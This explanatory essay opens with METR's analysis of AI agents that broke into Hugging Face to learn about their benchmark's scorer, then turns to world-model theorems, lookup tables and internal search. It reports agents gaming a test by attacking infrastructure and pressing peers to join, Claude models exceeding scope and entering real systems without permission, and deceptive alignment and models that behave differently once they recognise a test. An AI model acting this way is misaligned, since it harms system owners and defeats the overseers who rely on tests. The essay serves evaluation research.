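METR based its conclusion about motives on the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour.

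| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

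At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both of the top two reasons, so the labels barely distinguish between those reasons. When the AI system had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says these two were often ambiguous and that its staff didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The labelling was part of an analysis that relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

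Some of what the agents did doesn't fit a simple wish to pass. Several risked failing their own task to gather information about the scorer for the others. Most of them had little budget left or believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But one had a very large budget left, hesitated, and went ahead after other agents pressed it. Another agent said it would continue partly because its peers were doing so.

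The philosopher Raphaël Millière has noted that METR's reading implies a testable counterfactual, that the agents would have stopped if they had known the truth about the scorer. Like the mouse on the ice, an agent that attacks a site only to pass should stop when the attack no longer helps it pass.

The experiment would be a good test of whether the agents were trying to pass, but it wouldn't show whether they were after the scorer or the solutions. An agent that wanted a legitimate-looking solution only to satisfy the imagined check would also stop when it learned there was no check. To tell these motives apart, a tester would have to change what the agents expected to find.

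| What the agents learn | If they want to understand the scorer | If they want solutions | If they want access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is enough to pass | Stop | Stop | Carry on |
| The site has solutions but nothing about the scorer | Stop | Carry on | Carry on |
| The site has the scorer's code but no solutions | Carry on | Stop | Carry on |

### What a rerun would take

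The test would work only if the agents believed what they were told about the scorer. They had formed their view of it by reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they might think a message contradicting that view was a trick. Before seeing whether each agent joined the attack, a tester could ask it what it thought the scorer checked, or look for this in its reasoning. Some agents should also get an equally official message about something irrelevant. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell whether agents stopped because they had learned about the scorer or because they realised someone was watching. Agents might also behave differently if they recognised the rerun as a test.

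The experiment would need to run in a sealed copy of the setting, with a stand-in for Hugging Face and enough agents for them to influence one another. If 700 agents talk to each other and all of them stop, the tester has seen one group stop, not 700 independent decisions, so the experiment would need several separate groups for each message. It would also be expensive. METR estimates that its analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models.

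A tester could run a version that takes less work by cutting off one agent's saved transcript just before the agent joined, adding the truth about the scorer and letting the model continue. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a model may carry on with whatever its transcript shows it doing, which would complicate the test. The tester would therefore need to cut the transcript early, before it was full of attempts to cheat, and compare several cutting points.

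Testing even a single agent takes many reruns if it misbehaves only some of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a different cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, even if correcting the model's belief had no effect, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no such behaviour in ten reruns and about a 1% chance in 20.

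False beliefs have played a part in other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems without permission during tests. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The corresponding experiment would be to tell the model that the systems were real and see whether it stayed out of them.

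In July, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, The Decoder reported. METR didn't get that access for the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it afterwards, so even its own researchers couldn't use it. The agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

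Nobody appears to have published a rerun in which the agents knew the truth about the scorer. A rerun could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though the public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. This would show what Sol does when it learns that its answer is good enough, but it would not explain why the model that did most of the attacking acted as it did.

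## What adaptation proves about internal world models

A system that copes well with changed circumstances seems to need a world model, meaning information inside it about how its environment responds to its actions. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often summarise as "any good controller must contain a model of what it controls". Their actual result is weaker, because a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without internal representations.

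Two newer theorems from Google DeepMind researchers show that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned how their environment works. They also show how a tester could reconstruct that knowledge from an agent's choices, without the access to activations that researchers needed to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of its grid.

### What a mouse's choices reveal about the ice

Suppose the mouse on the ice knows that the cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9, and a tester wants to know how slippery the mouse thinks the floor is. The tester adds a lever that delivers the same cheese with a known probability r, and lets the mouse choose between pressing the lever and stepping right. The tester then raises r until the mouse switches to the lever.

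If the mouse switches at r = 0.70, it must expect stepping right to bring cheese 70% of the time. The tester can solve for p, the probability of moving as intended:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.70, so p = 0.75

The tester has learned how slippery the mouse believes the ice is from its choices alone. This example simplifies the idea behind both theorems, and it assumes that the mouse cares only about cheese. A mouse that hates walking on ice might press the lever as soon as r reached 0.60, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it expected p to be 0.625.

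The mouse could also be mistaken about the ice. If it thinks p is 0.65, it switches at r = 0.62, and for values of r between 0.62 and 0.70 it presses the lever when it should step right. This lowers its chance of getting the cheese by up to 8 percentage points. This shortfall from the best possible choice is called regret. If a mouse's regret stays below 0.08 at every setting of the lever, its estimate of p must therefore be within 0.1 of the true value.

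### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from the definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* and ask what an agent must know to adapt well.

In this setting, an agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment. The tester knows the agent's goal and which variables matter, but not how those variables affect one another. The agent has to cope with every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or turning yes into no. It also has to cope with every random mixture of these interventions, including changes to variables it can't observe.

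One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give patients a painkiller. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the painkiller is worth 4 to a patient with inflammation and −2 to a patient without it, because of side effects. Withholding it is worth 0. Neither the doctor nor the tester can see who has inflammation, and the tester wants to find out what the doctor knows about how infection affects inflammation.

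Suppose a treatment clears every patient's infection but leaves half of them with inflammation. The painkiller is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, so the doctor should give it. If another treatment removed all inflammation, the painkiller would be worth −2 and the doctor should withhold it. The tester mixes the two populations so that each patient comes from the first with probability m. The doctor knows m but not which population a given patient comes from. The painkiller is worth m × 1 − (1 − m) × 2 = 3m − 2 on average, so the doctor switches at m = 2/3.

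If a share s of the first population has inflammation, the switch comes at m = 1/(3s), so a tester who sees the switch can calculate s from m. The tester can repeat this with other populations.

| Population mixed with the inflammation-free one | Doctor switches at | Share with inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the infection | m = 0.67 | 50% |
| Everybody has the infection | m = 0.42 | 80% |
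| Ordinary patients | m = 0.60 | 56% |

The first two rows show that infection causes inflammation. The third then implies that 20% of ordinary patients have the infection, because 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. The tester has now recovered the whole causal model from decisions about a painkiller, given the theory's assumption that the tester's list of variables includes every common cause.

Richens and Everitt prove in general that if an agent chooses optimally after each of these changes, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. They exclude tasks where the best choice never depends on the environment, and the theorem can also fail in rare, finely balanced cases. For example, an agent that cares only about the average outcome has no reason to respond to a variable that changes how much outcomes vary but not their average.

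A tester can recover an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. When the agent's regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The tester may miss weak causal links but won't find false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose with low regret after such changes.

They tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. Even when the agent could lose up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method found which variable caused the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulations that calculated the best choice from the true environment but sometimes picked the worse one, so the experiment shows that the method works despite some mistakes. It doesn't show that trained systems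 adapt well enough for the method to work on them.

The theorem doesn't cover the mouse on the ice, because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. The mouse's step changes its position, whereas a painkiller doesn't change the infection. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

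The timing of adaptation also matters. Richens and Everitt focus mainly on agents that adapt as soon as they learn of a change, like the frozen language model that reads news about the mug shop's customers. A single decision rule, with the news as one of its inputs, then contains the whole causal model. If engineers instead retrain a program after each change, a tester could still recover the model from the full collection of programs, but no single program has to contain it.

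### Pursuing many goals in the same environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

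The agent can see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rules that don't change. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that its choices then determine the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

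√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot replaces the mouse, and the tester wants to find P, the probability that a step right from the middle square reaches the right square. The robot first moves left or right, then attempts this step 100 times, returning to the middle each time. If its first move is left, it must succeed at most k times. If its first move is right, it must succeed more than k times. A perfect robot picks whichever result is more likely. If P is 0.75, it picks "more than k" as the tester raises k, then switches to "at most k" when k reaches 75. The tester divides 75 by 100 to get P = 0.75.

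The tester needs only the robot's first move for each value of k. A goal with 100 attempts has depth 201, one for the first move and two for each attempt. For a robot that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula gives these limits when P is 0.75:

| Attempts | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 |

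Long goals are so demanding that even a poor agent's behavior reveals a lot about its environment. If a robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 attempts, its behavior still reveals the probability P to within about 0.04. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. If an outcome has a 1% chance and the goals have 100 attempts, the error can be as large as the probability itself, so a competent agent may never have learned that the outcome is possible.

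Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table shows some of the average errors.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
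| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The procedure still worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Beyond a depth of about 50, longer goals hardly helped. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, so its estimate of a 20% chance would be off by about 0.03 on average.

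The experiment's weakness is that its agents were built around world models. Each agent estimated the probabilities from its training steps and planned with them. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so it did recover a hidden model, but one already known to exist. The theorem would be more surprising for an agent trained without an explicit model, which the experiment didn't include.

### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

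Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it has to achieve on the next step without revealing any of these probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If the robot steps right when told to reach the right square at once, this shows only that stepping right is at least as likely to work as stepping left. Both might work 1% of the time, or both might work 99% of the time.

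The mouse with the lever also looks only one step ahead, yet its choices reveal p because the tester keeps changing the lever. Each change sets the mouse's step against a different known probability. In a fixed environment, the robot's long goals serve the same purpose by setting different targets for the number of successes. So the exemption seems to depend less on how far ahead an agent looks than on whether its task ever requires it to know how likely something is.

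The two theorems also recover different kinds of knowledge. An agent in a fixed environment might predict the next hour's barometer reading and weather perfectly without knowing that forcing the needle up won't bring sunshine. It needs that causal knowledge only if someone might tamper with the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

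### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would achieve at least half and reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as making a step either succeed several times in a row or fail several times in a row.

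The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. It holds because the goals have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to judge at the start which outcome is more likely, and it may even achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, and that it can fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes.

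This makes the 2025 theorem less surprising than its title suggests. The goals in the proof are bets about probabilities, so an agent that does well on them has to know those probabilities in some sense. An agent that is good at everyday tasks may never have faced such a bet. Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also work, but leave identifying them to future research.

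*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that if an agent only bets on whether an event will happen, its choices needn't reveal the event's probability, since it should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. The choices do reveal the probability if the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and the tester varies those odds. This is the formal counterpart of the mouse's lever. With ten settings at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a mouse that values stepping right at 70% will step right at the seven lowest settings, and seven out of ten gives 0.70.

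Nayebi requires the agent to do well only on average, which is more realistic than requiring it never to do badly, but the guarantee is correspondingly loose. With ten settings and an average regret of 1%, his formula allows a typical error of 0.15.

He also derives a result about memory. Suppose the tester sometimes scatters grit on the ice before the mouse arrives at the middle square, and the floor looks the same either way. If the grit changes which bet is clearly better, a mouse that doesn't remember seeing it will lose on one kind of floor or the other. To keep regret low, the mouse's memory must therefore distinguish the two histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies a harder case in which nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can know this only from its memory of what has happened so far.

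### Recovering a model doesn't show that the agent uses it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning. A chart of the straight-line distances between cities illustrates the difference. The chart contains all the information needed to draw a map of the cities' relative positions. But the chart itself doesn't include a map, and someone who looks up the distance from Leeds to York doesn't use one.

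In the same way, a tester can calculate p from the mouse's switching point without there being anything in the mouse's brain that stands for p. The mouse might have learned by trial and error to press the lever whenever it pays more than 70% of the time. The tester did the algebra that turned 0.70 into 0.75. (Whether something as simple as a lookup table could adapt across a wide enough range of cases is a separate dispute.)

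Richens and colleagues point out that, since a neural network's choices depend on its activations, the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must also encode a world model. But the theorems don't guarantee that a simple probe could read this model, and they don't show that the agent uses it. Showing that the agent uses it would take an experiment like the one in which Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations.

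Richens and colleagues hope that developers will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. For this purpose, the extracted model only has to be accurate, whether or not the agent itself ever consults it. Extraction is much less informative about whether the agent is planning.

### How much a real test can establish

Both theorems assume competence over a far wider range of situations than any test of agency covers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With goals of 100 attempts and an efficient search for each switching point, the tester would need about seven questions for each probability, or 14,000 in all. Reading the agent's first moves would take little effort, but checking that it is competent would require letting it carry out the goals. Measuring its exact shortfall would also require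 knowing the best possible success rate, which depends on the probabilities the tester is trying to find.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that a different model of the environment can then fit the same policy. It argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at certain critical steps, such as bottlenecks, and it aims to certify those parts of the model instead of the whole. Richens and Everitt similarly expect that agents that handle fewer changes will reveal some causal knowledge, but not a complete model.

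The original tests with the mouse on the ice establish very little about its world model. If the chance of moving as intended falls from 75% to 25% and the mouse starts aiming away from the cheese, this shows only that it can tell whether the floor usually carries it the right way or the wrong way. It would behave the same if it estimated the two chances at 51% and 49%. Nayebi's even-odds bets and the mug shop's choice between £8 and £10 have the same limitation.

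A tester could learn more from the mug shop by adding an alternative with a known payoff. Suppose mugs cost £4, the price is fixed at £10, and the frozen language model can either run the shop for the week or rent it out for a fixed fee. If it accepts fees above £600 and refuses lower ones, it expects to sell 100 mugs. The tester could then mention in the prompt that a rival has opened next door, without giving any sales figures, and repeat the offers. If the threshold falls to £420, the model now expects to sell 70.

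## Whether passing the tests amounts to internal search

Suppose the language model in the mug shop switches to the right price every time its customers change. It might do this by internal search, which here would mean going through the possible prices, working out the profit from each and picking the best. It might also do it in some other way, and the prices alone don't show which. A defender of interventional tests could reply that nobody needs to know:

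1. Internal search matters to risk because a system that searches will find new means to its end when circumstances change.
2. Interventional tests measure that disposition directly.
3. So a system that passes has what matters, whatever its internals.

This leaves open whether a system that passes is searching. The claim is that a tester who never finds out has lost nothing important.

Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by how they adapt, provide most of the support for the second step. They want to find AI systems with goals that their designers didn't intend. Their definition doesn't mention search, and they don't claim their experiments detect it.

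### Behaviour in every possible situation

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argues that two systems are equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in every environment, even if one is only an enormous lookup table. He says we ask about goals because we want to predict whether AI systems will be safe and useful, and that depends on what they do. Similarly, if you want to know whether a man is angry only to predict whether he will punch you, it doesn't matter whether his anger is real or feigned, as long as he would act the same way in every situation.

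Critics replied that anger is an internal state that causes punches, and that defining it by its effects would miss a lot. They thought the same was true of goals. Shimi conceded that one of his arguments probably failed, but still held that identical behaviour means identical goal-directedness.

Shimi's view gives less support to behavioural tests than it seems to, because it concerns a system's complete behaviour, which nobody can observe. He agrees that in practice we have to learn about goal-directedness by looking inside the system, and objects only to making internals part of the definition.

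A tester with a few hundred runs has to guess how the system would behave in situations they haven't tested, and knowing how it works internally can improve the guess. AlphaGo, for example, searches through possible continuations of a game, but one of its networks plays well without any search. Knowing whether the full system or the network alone was playing would help someone predict its moves in new positions, even though they might not be able to tell from watching a few games.

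### What else people want from internals

Hubinger and colleagues agree that search matters partly because a system that searches can work out what to do in a new situation, while one that relies on rules learned in training may need more training first. They also give a simple model of when training will produce each kind of system.

In the model, training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. The system will face N situations, and each needs its own policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on teaching the system to do x bits of search for itself, and it divides the rest of the budget among the situations. The total optimisation for each situation is then:

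(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the budget is 10,000 bits and teaching each bit of search takes 100 bits (both numbers are invented). Training can then teach at most 100 bits of search.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation with maximum search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, ready-made rules work better when a system faces few situations, and search works better when it faces many. They call the model's simplifications questionable, but it suggests that tests with many varied and unfamiliar situations give better evidence of whether a system can find new means to a goal, because rules learned in training are least likely to cover those situations.

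People who want to examine a model's internals also want things that a record of adaptation doesn't provide, such as an explanation of the model's behavior. If the shop's model starts overcharging, its owner will want to know what to fix, and whether a fix has removed the cause or only hidden it.

Another is knowledge of the objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's search uses from its "behavioral objective", the one its behaviour appears to serve. The two can match throughout training and differ later, as they did for the program that learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

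Looking inside a system to read its objective could also reveal a problem before anything goes wrong. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible failure they call deceptive alignment, in which a system learns what its training rewards and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Such a system could keep passing tests for as long as passing served that other goal.

The defender can answer, correctly in principle, that a hidden objective matters only because of what the system will eventually do, and that a wide enough range of tests would reveal it. But a tester can't give a system access to a real power grid to see whether it would take over, and a simulated grid works as a test only if the system mistakes it for a real one.

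### Adapting without searching

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking everything up. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one side's replies make sense. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line.

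Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. Similarly, the thermostat's designers did the adapting for it. He thinks the method would also work for a robot with a body, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only a limited number of different inputs in a given time.

Block argues against a definition of intelligence, but we can imagine a similar machine for goals. A shop could have a table that gives the most profitable price for every possible combination of costs and customers. By using the table, it would adapt perfectly without searching for the best price.

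This shows that passing the tests isn't the same as searching. It doesn't refute the defender, who said only that adaptation is what matters, because a rival shop would find the complete table as hard to beat as a shopkeeper who worked everything out. But an incomplete table that happens to contain all the tests could still mislead the tester.

### How large a table would have to be

A table with 100 entries can pass any 100 fixed tests if its maker knows them in advance. Now suppose each situation has 60 features, each either present or absent, and the right action can depend on all of them. A table that covers every combination needs 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Filling it at a million entries a second would take more than 36,000 years.

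A tester can use this by choosing combinations at random after the system is frozen. Even a table with a billion entries has about a one-in-a-billion chance of containing any particular combination. If the missing entries are filled by guessing between two equally likely actions, the chance of getting all 20 surprise tests right is about one in a million. Twenty surprise tests can therefore be better evidence than 100 tests the system's makers have seen in advance.

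The numbers are far larger for conversation. Block imagines an objector who puts the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) limits the judge to short messages made mostly of common words, to keep the table small. That still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, and a table for the whole conversation would need well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

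Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't support the claim that a real system passed by lookup alone. The table would have to be too large for a real system, provided that the tests were varied and the system's makers couldn't predict them.

### Rules that cover every case

The counting argument rules out only systems that store a separate answer for each case. If the right action depends on just one of the 60 features, a two-line rule covers all 2⁶⁰ combinations. A mouse that always walks towards the smell of cheese will find the cheese without a plan, whatever the colour of the walls or the time of day.

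More complicated adaptation can also come from a compact rule. Suppose that customers would buy n₈ mugs at £8 and n₁₀ at £10, and that they always buy more at the lower price. The shop could work out this threshold:

c* = (8 × n₈ − 10 × n₁₀) / (n₈ − n₁₀)

The shop charges £8 if a mug costs less than c* and £10 if it costs more. The new customers buy 110 mugs at £8 or 60 at £10, so c* is (880 − 600)/50, or £5.60. So the shop charges them £8 when mugs cost £4 or £5, and £10 when they cost £6. For the old customers, who buy 120 mugs at £8 or 100 at £10, c* is −£2, so the shop always charges £10.

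These are the same prices that the language model chose in the earlier example. The formula never calculates a profit. Whoever did the algebra compared the two profits once, for every case, and the shop uses the result. Training can similarly compress the results of planning into a policy that no longer plans.

A tester could try to detect the formula by allowing a third price, £9. Suppose mugs cost £4 and the new customers would buy 95 of them at £9. The shop's profit would be £475 at £9, compared with £440 at £8 and £360 at £10. A system that goes through all the prices will charge £9, while the formula will still charge £8. But a longer formula could handle three prices, so a system that charges £9 can adapt to more options but may still not be searching.

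McDermott describes how a table stops being a pure table as its makers try to shrink it. If a judge says, "My name is Pradeep," and asks about the name later, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that stores the name and inserts it later needs only one. He argues that savings like this barely reduce the table's size, and that anyone who wanted a much smaller program would have to solve hard problems about language and knowledge. Such a program would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

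He also questions whether the full table lacks intelligence. Someone could produce it automatically by rewriting an intelligent program to store every answer in advance, and he argues that we can't assume the rewriting removed the intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses a similar analogy from computer science. A nondeterministic automaton is a simple machine that can follow several paths at once as it reads its input. We can always convert it into a deterministic one, which gives the same answers by following a single path, but the conversion can turn 60 internal states into as many as 2⁶⁰. Real systems have limited memory, so their size is a clue to how they work internally.

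A system that passes many surprise tests probably has either a compact rule or some form of search. Both can handle cases the tester didn't try. They are most likely to behave differently when the situation changes in a way the rule doesn't cover, such as a new price, and the tester may not think of that change. The world-model theorems don't help distinguish a rule from search, because a system's choices can reveal a model that it never uses to plan.

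### Searching without adapting

A system that searches can also fail the tests. In the simplest case, a planner fails because it never learns about the change. Telling it solves this problem.

A planner that conceals its aims is harder to test. Block distinguishes the capacity to behave intelligently from the disposition to do so. He points out that a machine might have the capacity but not the disposition if it believed that acting intelligently was against its interests. Similarly, a system that can pursue a goal may not show this ability during a test, so a failed test may be weak evidence about what the system can do.

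Philosophers ran into related problems when they tried to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a cat waiting for a mouse at a mousehole. Its owner is ready to offer it salmon as soon as a mouse comes out, so the cat would ignore the mouse. Defining the cat's goal by whether it would catch a mouse that appeared would wrongly imply that it was not waiting for one.

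Tugby compares this to a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever anyone touches the wire, so the wire is live only until someone tests it. Philosophers call such a device a fink. An object can also pass a test for a property it lacks. A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but it will break when struck if someone nearby hates the noise so much that he tears the dish apart. Philosophers call this mimicry, because the dish behaves as a fragile one would.

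It is hard to exclude such cases by saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered, because nobody can list everything that might interfere. If "interfere" just means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the statement is true of every cat, including one that doesn't want a mouse. Tugby doubts that anyone will find a good definition of this kind, and explores the idea that having a goal is a real property that explains how the system would behave.

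This is more a problem for definitions than for experiments, because a tester can check the room for salmon. It also becomes a problem for experiments if the test itself acts as the fink.

### Systems that recognise a test

Recent AI models often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described their rates of evaluation awareness, and of reasoning about being graded, as "significant". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this awareness significantly more often than earlier models did. Counting mentions misses cases where a model suspects a test without writing it down.

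*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's evaluation awareness is about 30% higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6. A system's beliefs about a test can also drive its behavior. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored.

Suppose the mug shop's model secretly wants high takings and knows that its owner is testing whether it seeks profit. Mugs cost £6 and the customers are price-sensitive.

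| Price | Profit | Takings |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | £220 | £880 |
| £10 | £240 | £600 |

In the real shop, the model would charge £8. If it recognises the test and sets its price to pass, it will charge £10. The owner will then wrongly conclude that it seeks profit, because the model, like the dish, behaves as though it had a property it lacks.

The owner is mistaken about which intervention took place. She meant to change only how the price affects profit. But a model that recognises the test has also learned that its price won't sell any real mugs and will affect a grade, so its response may have nothing to do with the customers. In a causal model with a variable for the grade, the owner has changed two effects of the AI model's action but attributes its response to only one of those changes.

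Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal whether a model behaves differently when tested. Surprise tests defeat a lookup table because its makers can't store an answer for each one, but a model that recognises tests needs only one extra rule, which is to behave differently whenever a situation looks like a test. If a thousand randomly chosen tests all look like tests, they all trigger that rule, and none of them shows how the model behaves otherwise.

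The tester can vary how obvious it is that the model is being tested. Half of the runs would contain clear signs of a test, such as round numbers and an invented company name, and the other half would look like an ordinary week at the shop. Within each half, some runs would report a change in the customers and others a change that doesn't matter. If the model responds differently to the change in the customers in the two halves, its behaviour in the obvious tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If it responds in the same way, the signs may make no difference to it, or it may have recognised the ordinary-looking runs as tests too.

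Testers can sometimes make the change real. The owner could lower the price of mugs at another shop she owns nearby, and the drop in the model's own sales would then appear in its data. The model might still infer that someone was watching, but the price it set would have real effects. This method is safe enough for mug prices but too dangerous for a power grid.

### What researchers can see inside

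Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, could make behavioural tests more trustworthy even if researchers never find a search process. If they could tell from a model's internals whether it took a situation for a test, they could discard the runs in which it did. Anthropic has already learned something similar from the internals of Claude Mythos 5, which indicate that the model is aware of crossing a line when it takes reckless or destructive actions for a user.

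MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness from behaviour, but they concede that a network's internals may reveal what its behaviour can't. If researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might be able to tell which outcomes it is directed towards, and the answer might hold when circumstances change. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues thought this research was in its infancy and behavioural methods were more practical for the time being. They also planned to apply their own measure to a network's hidden states.

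There is now some evidence that language models plan internally. Arghal and colleagues, who combined behavioural tests with probes, cite several studies in which models chose later parts of their output before writing the words leading up to them. Planning of this kind doesn't show that the models compared alternatives, which internal search requires.

Testers who examine a system's internals still have to decide which systems to use as examples of goal-seekers, just as those who rely on behaviour have to decide what a goal-seeker would do. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained detectors on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or frequent feedback. Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, so the reliability of their detectors depends on that assumption.

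The two approaches may also merge. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable. For example, a tester might erase what seems to be the stored goal and see whether the behaviour disappears. This test would intervene on the system's internals, so it would need the same access as interpretability.

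### The access that the tests require

Tests of behaviour don't need access to a system's weights or activations, but they need other things that can be just as hard to get, such as control of the environment. For an AI agent, this means controlling its tools, its files, the messages it gets from other agents and its operator's instructions, and being able to reset them all.

The tests also take many runs, because language models don't always do the same thing twice. Suppose a model charges £10 in 80% of runs, and news about the customers lowers this to 60%. A tester needs about 80 runs with the news and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The experiment that also varies the signs of a test has twice as many conditions, so it needs about 320 runs. If a model does something in only 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs to have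 a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Frozen models are easier to retest than mice, because a tester can restore a model to exactly the same state, whereas a mouse remembers yesterday's maze. The tester needs saved copies to do this, and a developer can end the experiment by withdrawing or changing the model.

The tester must also be able to inform the system about the change and check that it has understood. Asking the model what it believes may alert it to the test. With a frozen model, the tester can save the run just after the news arrives, ask one copy to predict how many mugs will sell at each price, and let another copy set the price without being asked. The two copies may reason differently, so the tester must repeat this many times. If mugs cost £4 each and the questioned copies nearly always predict sales of 60 at £10 and 110 at £8, then £8 would be more profitable by their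 own predictions. If the other copies still charge £10, ignorance of the customers is unlikely to be the reason.
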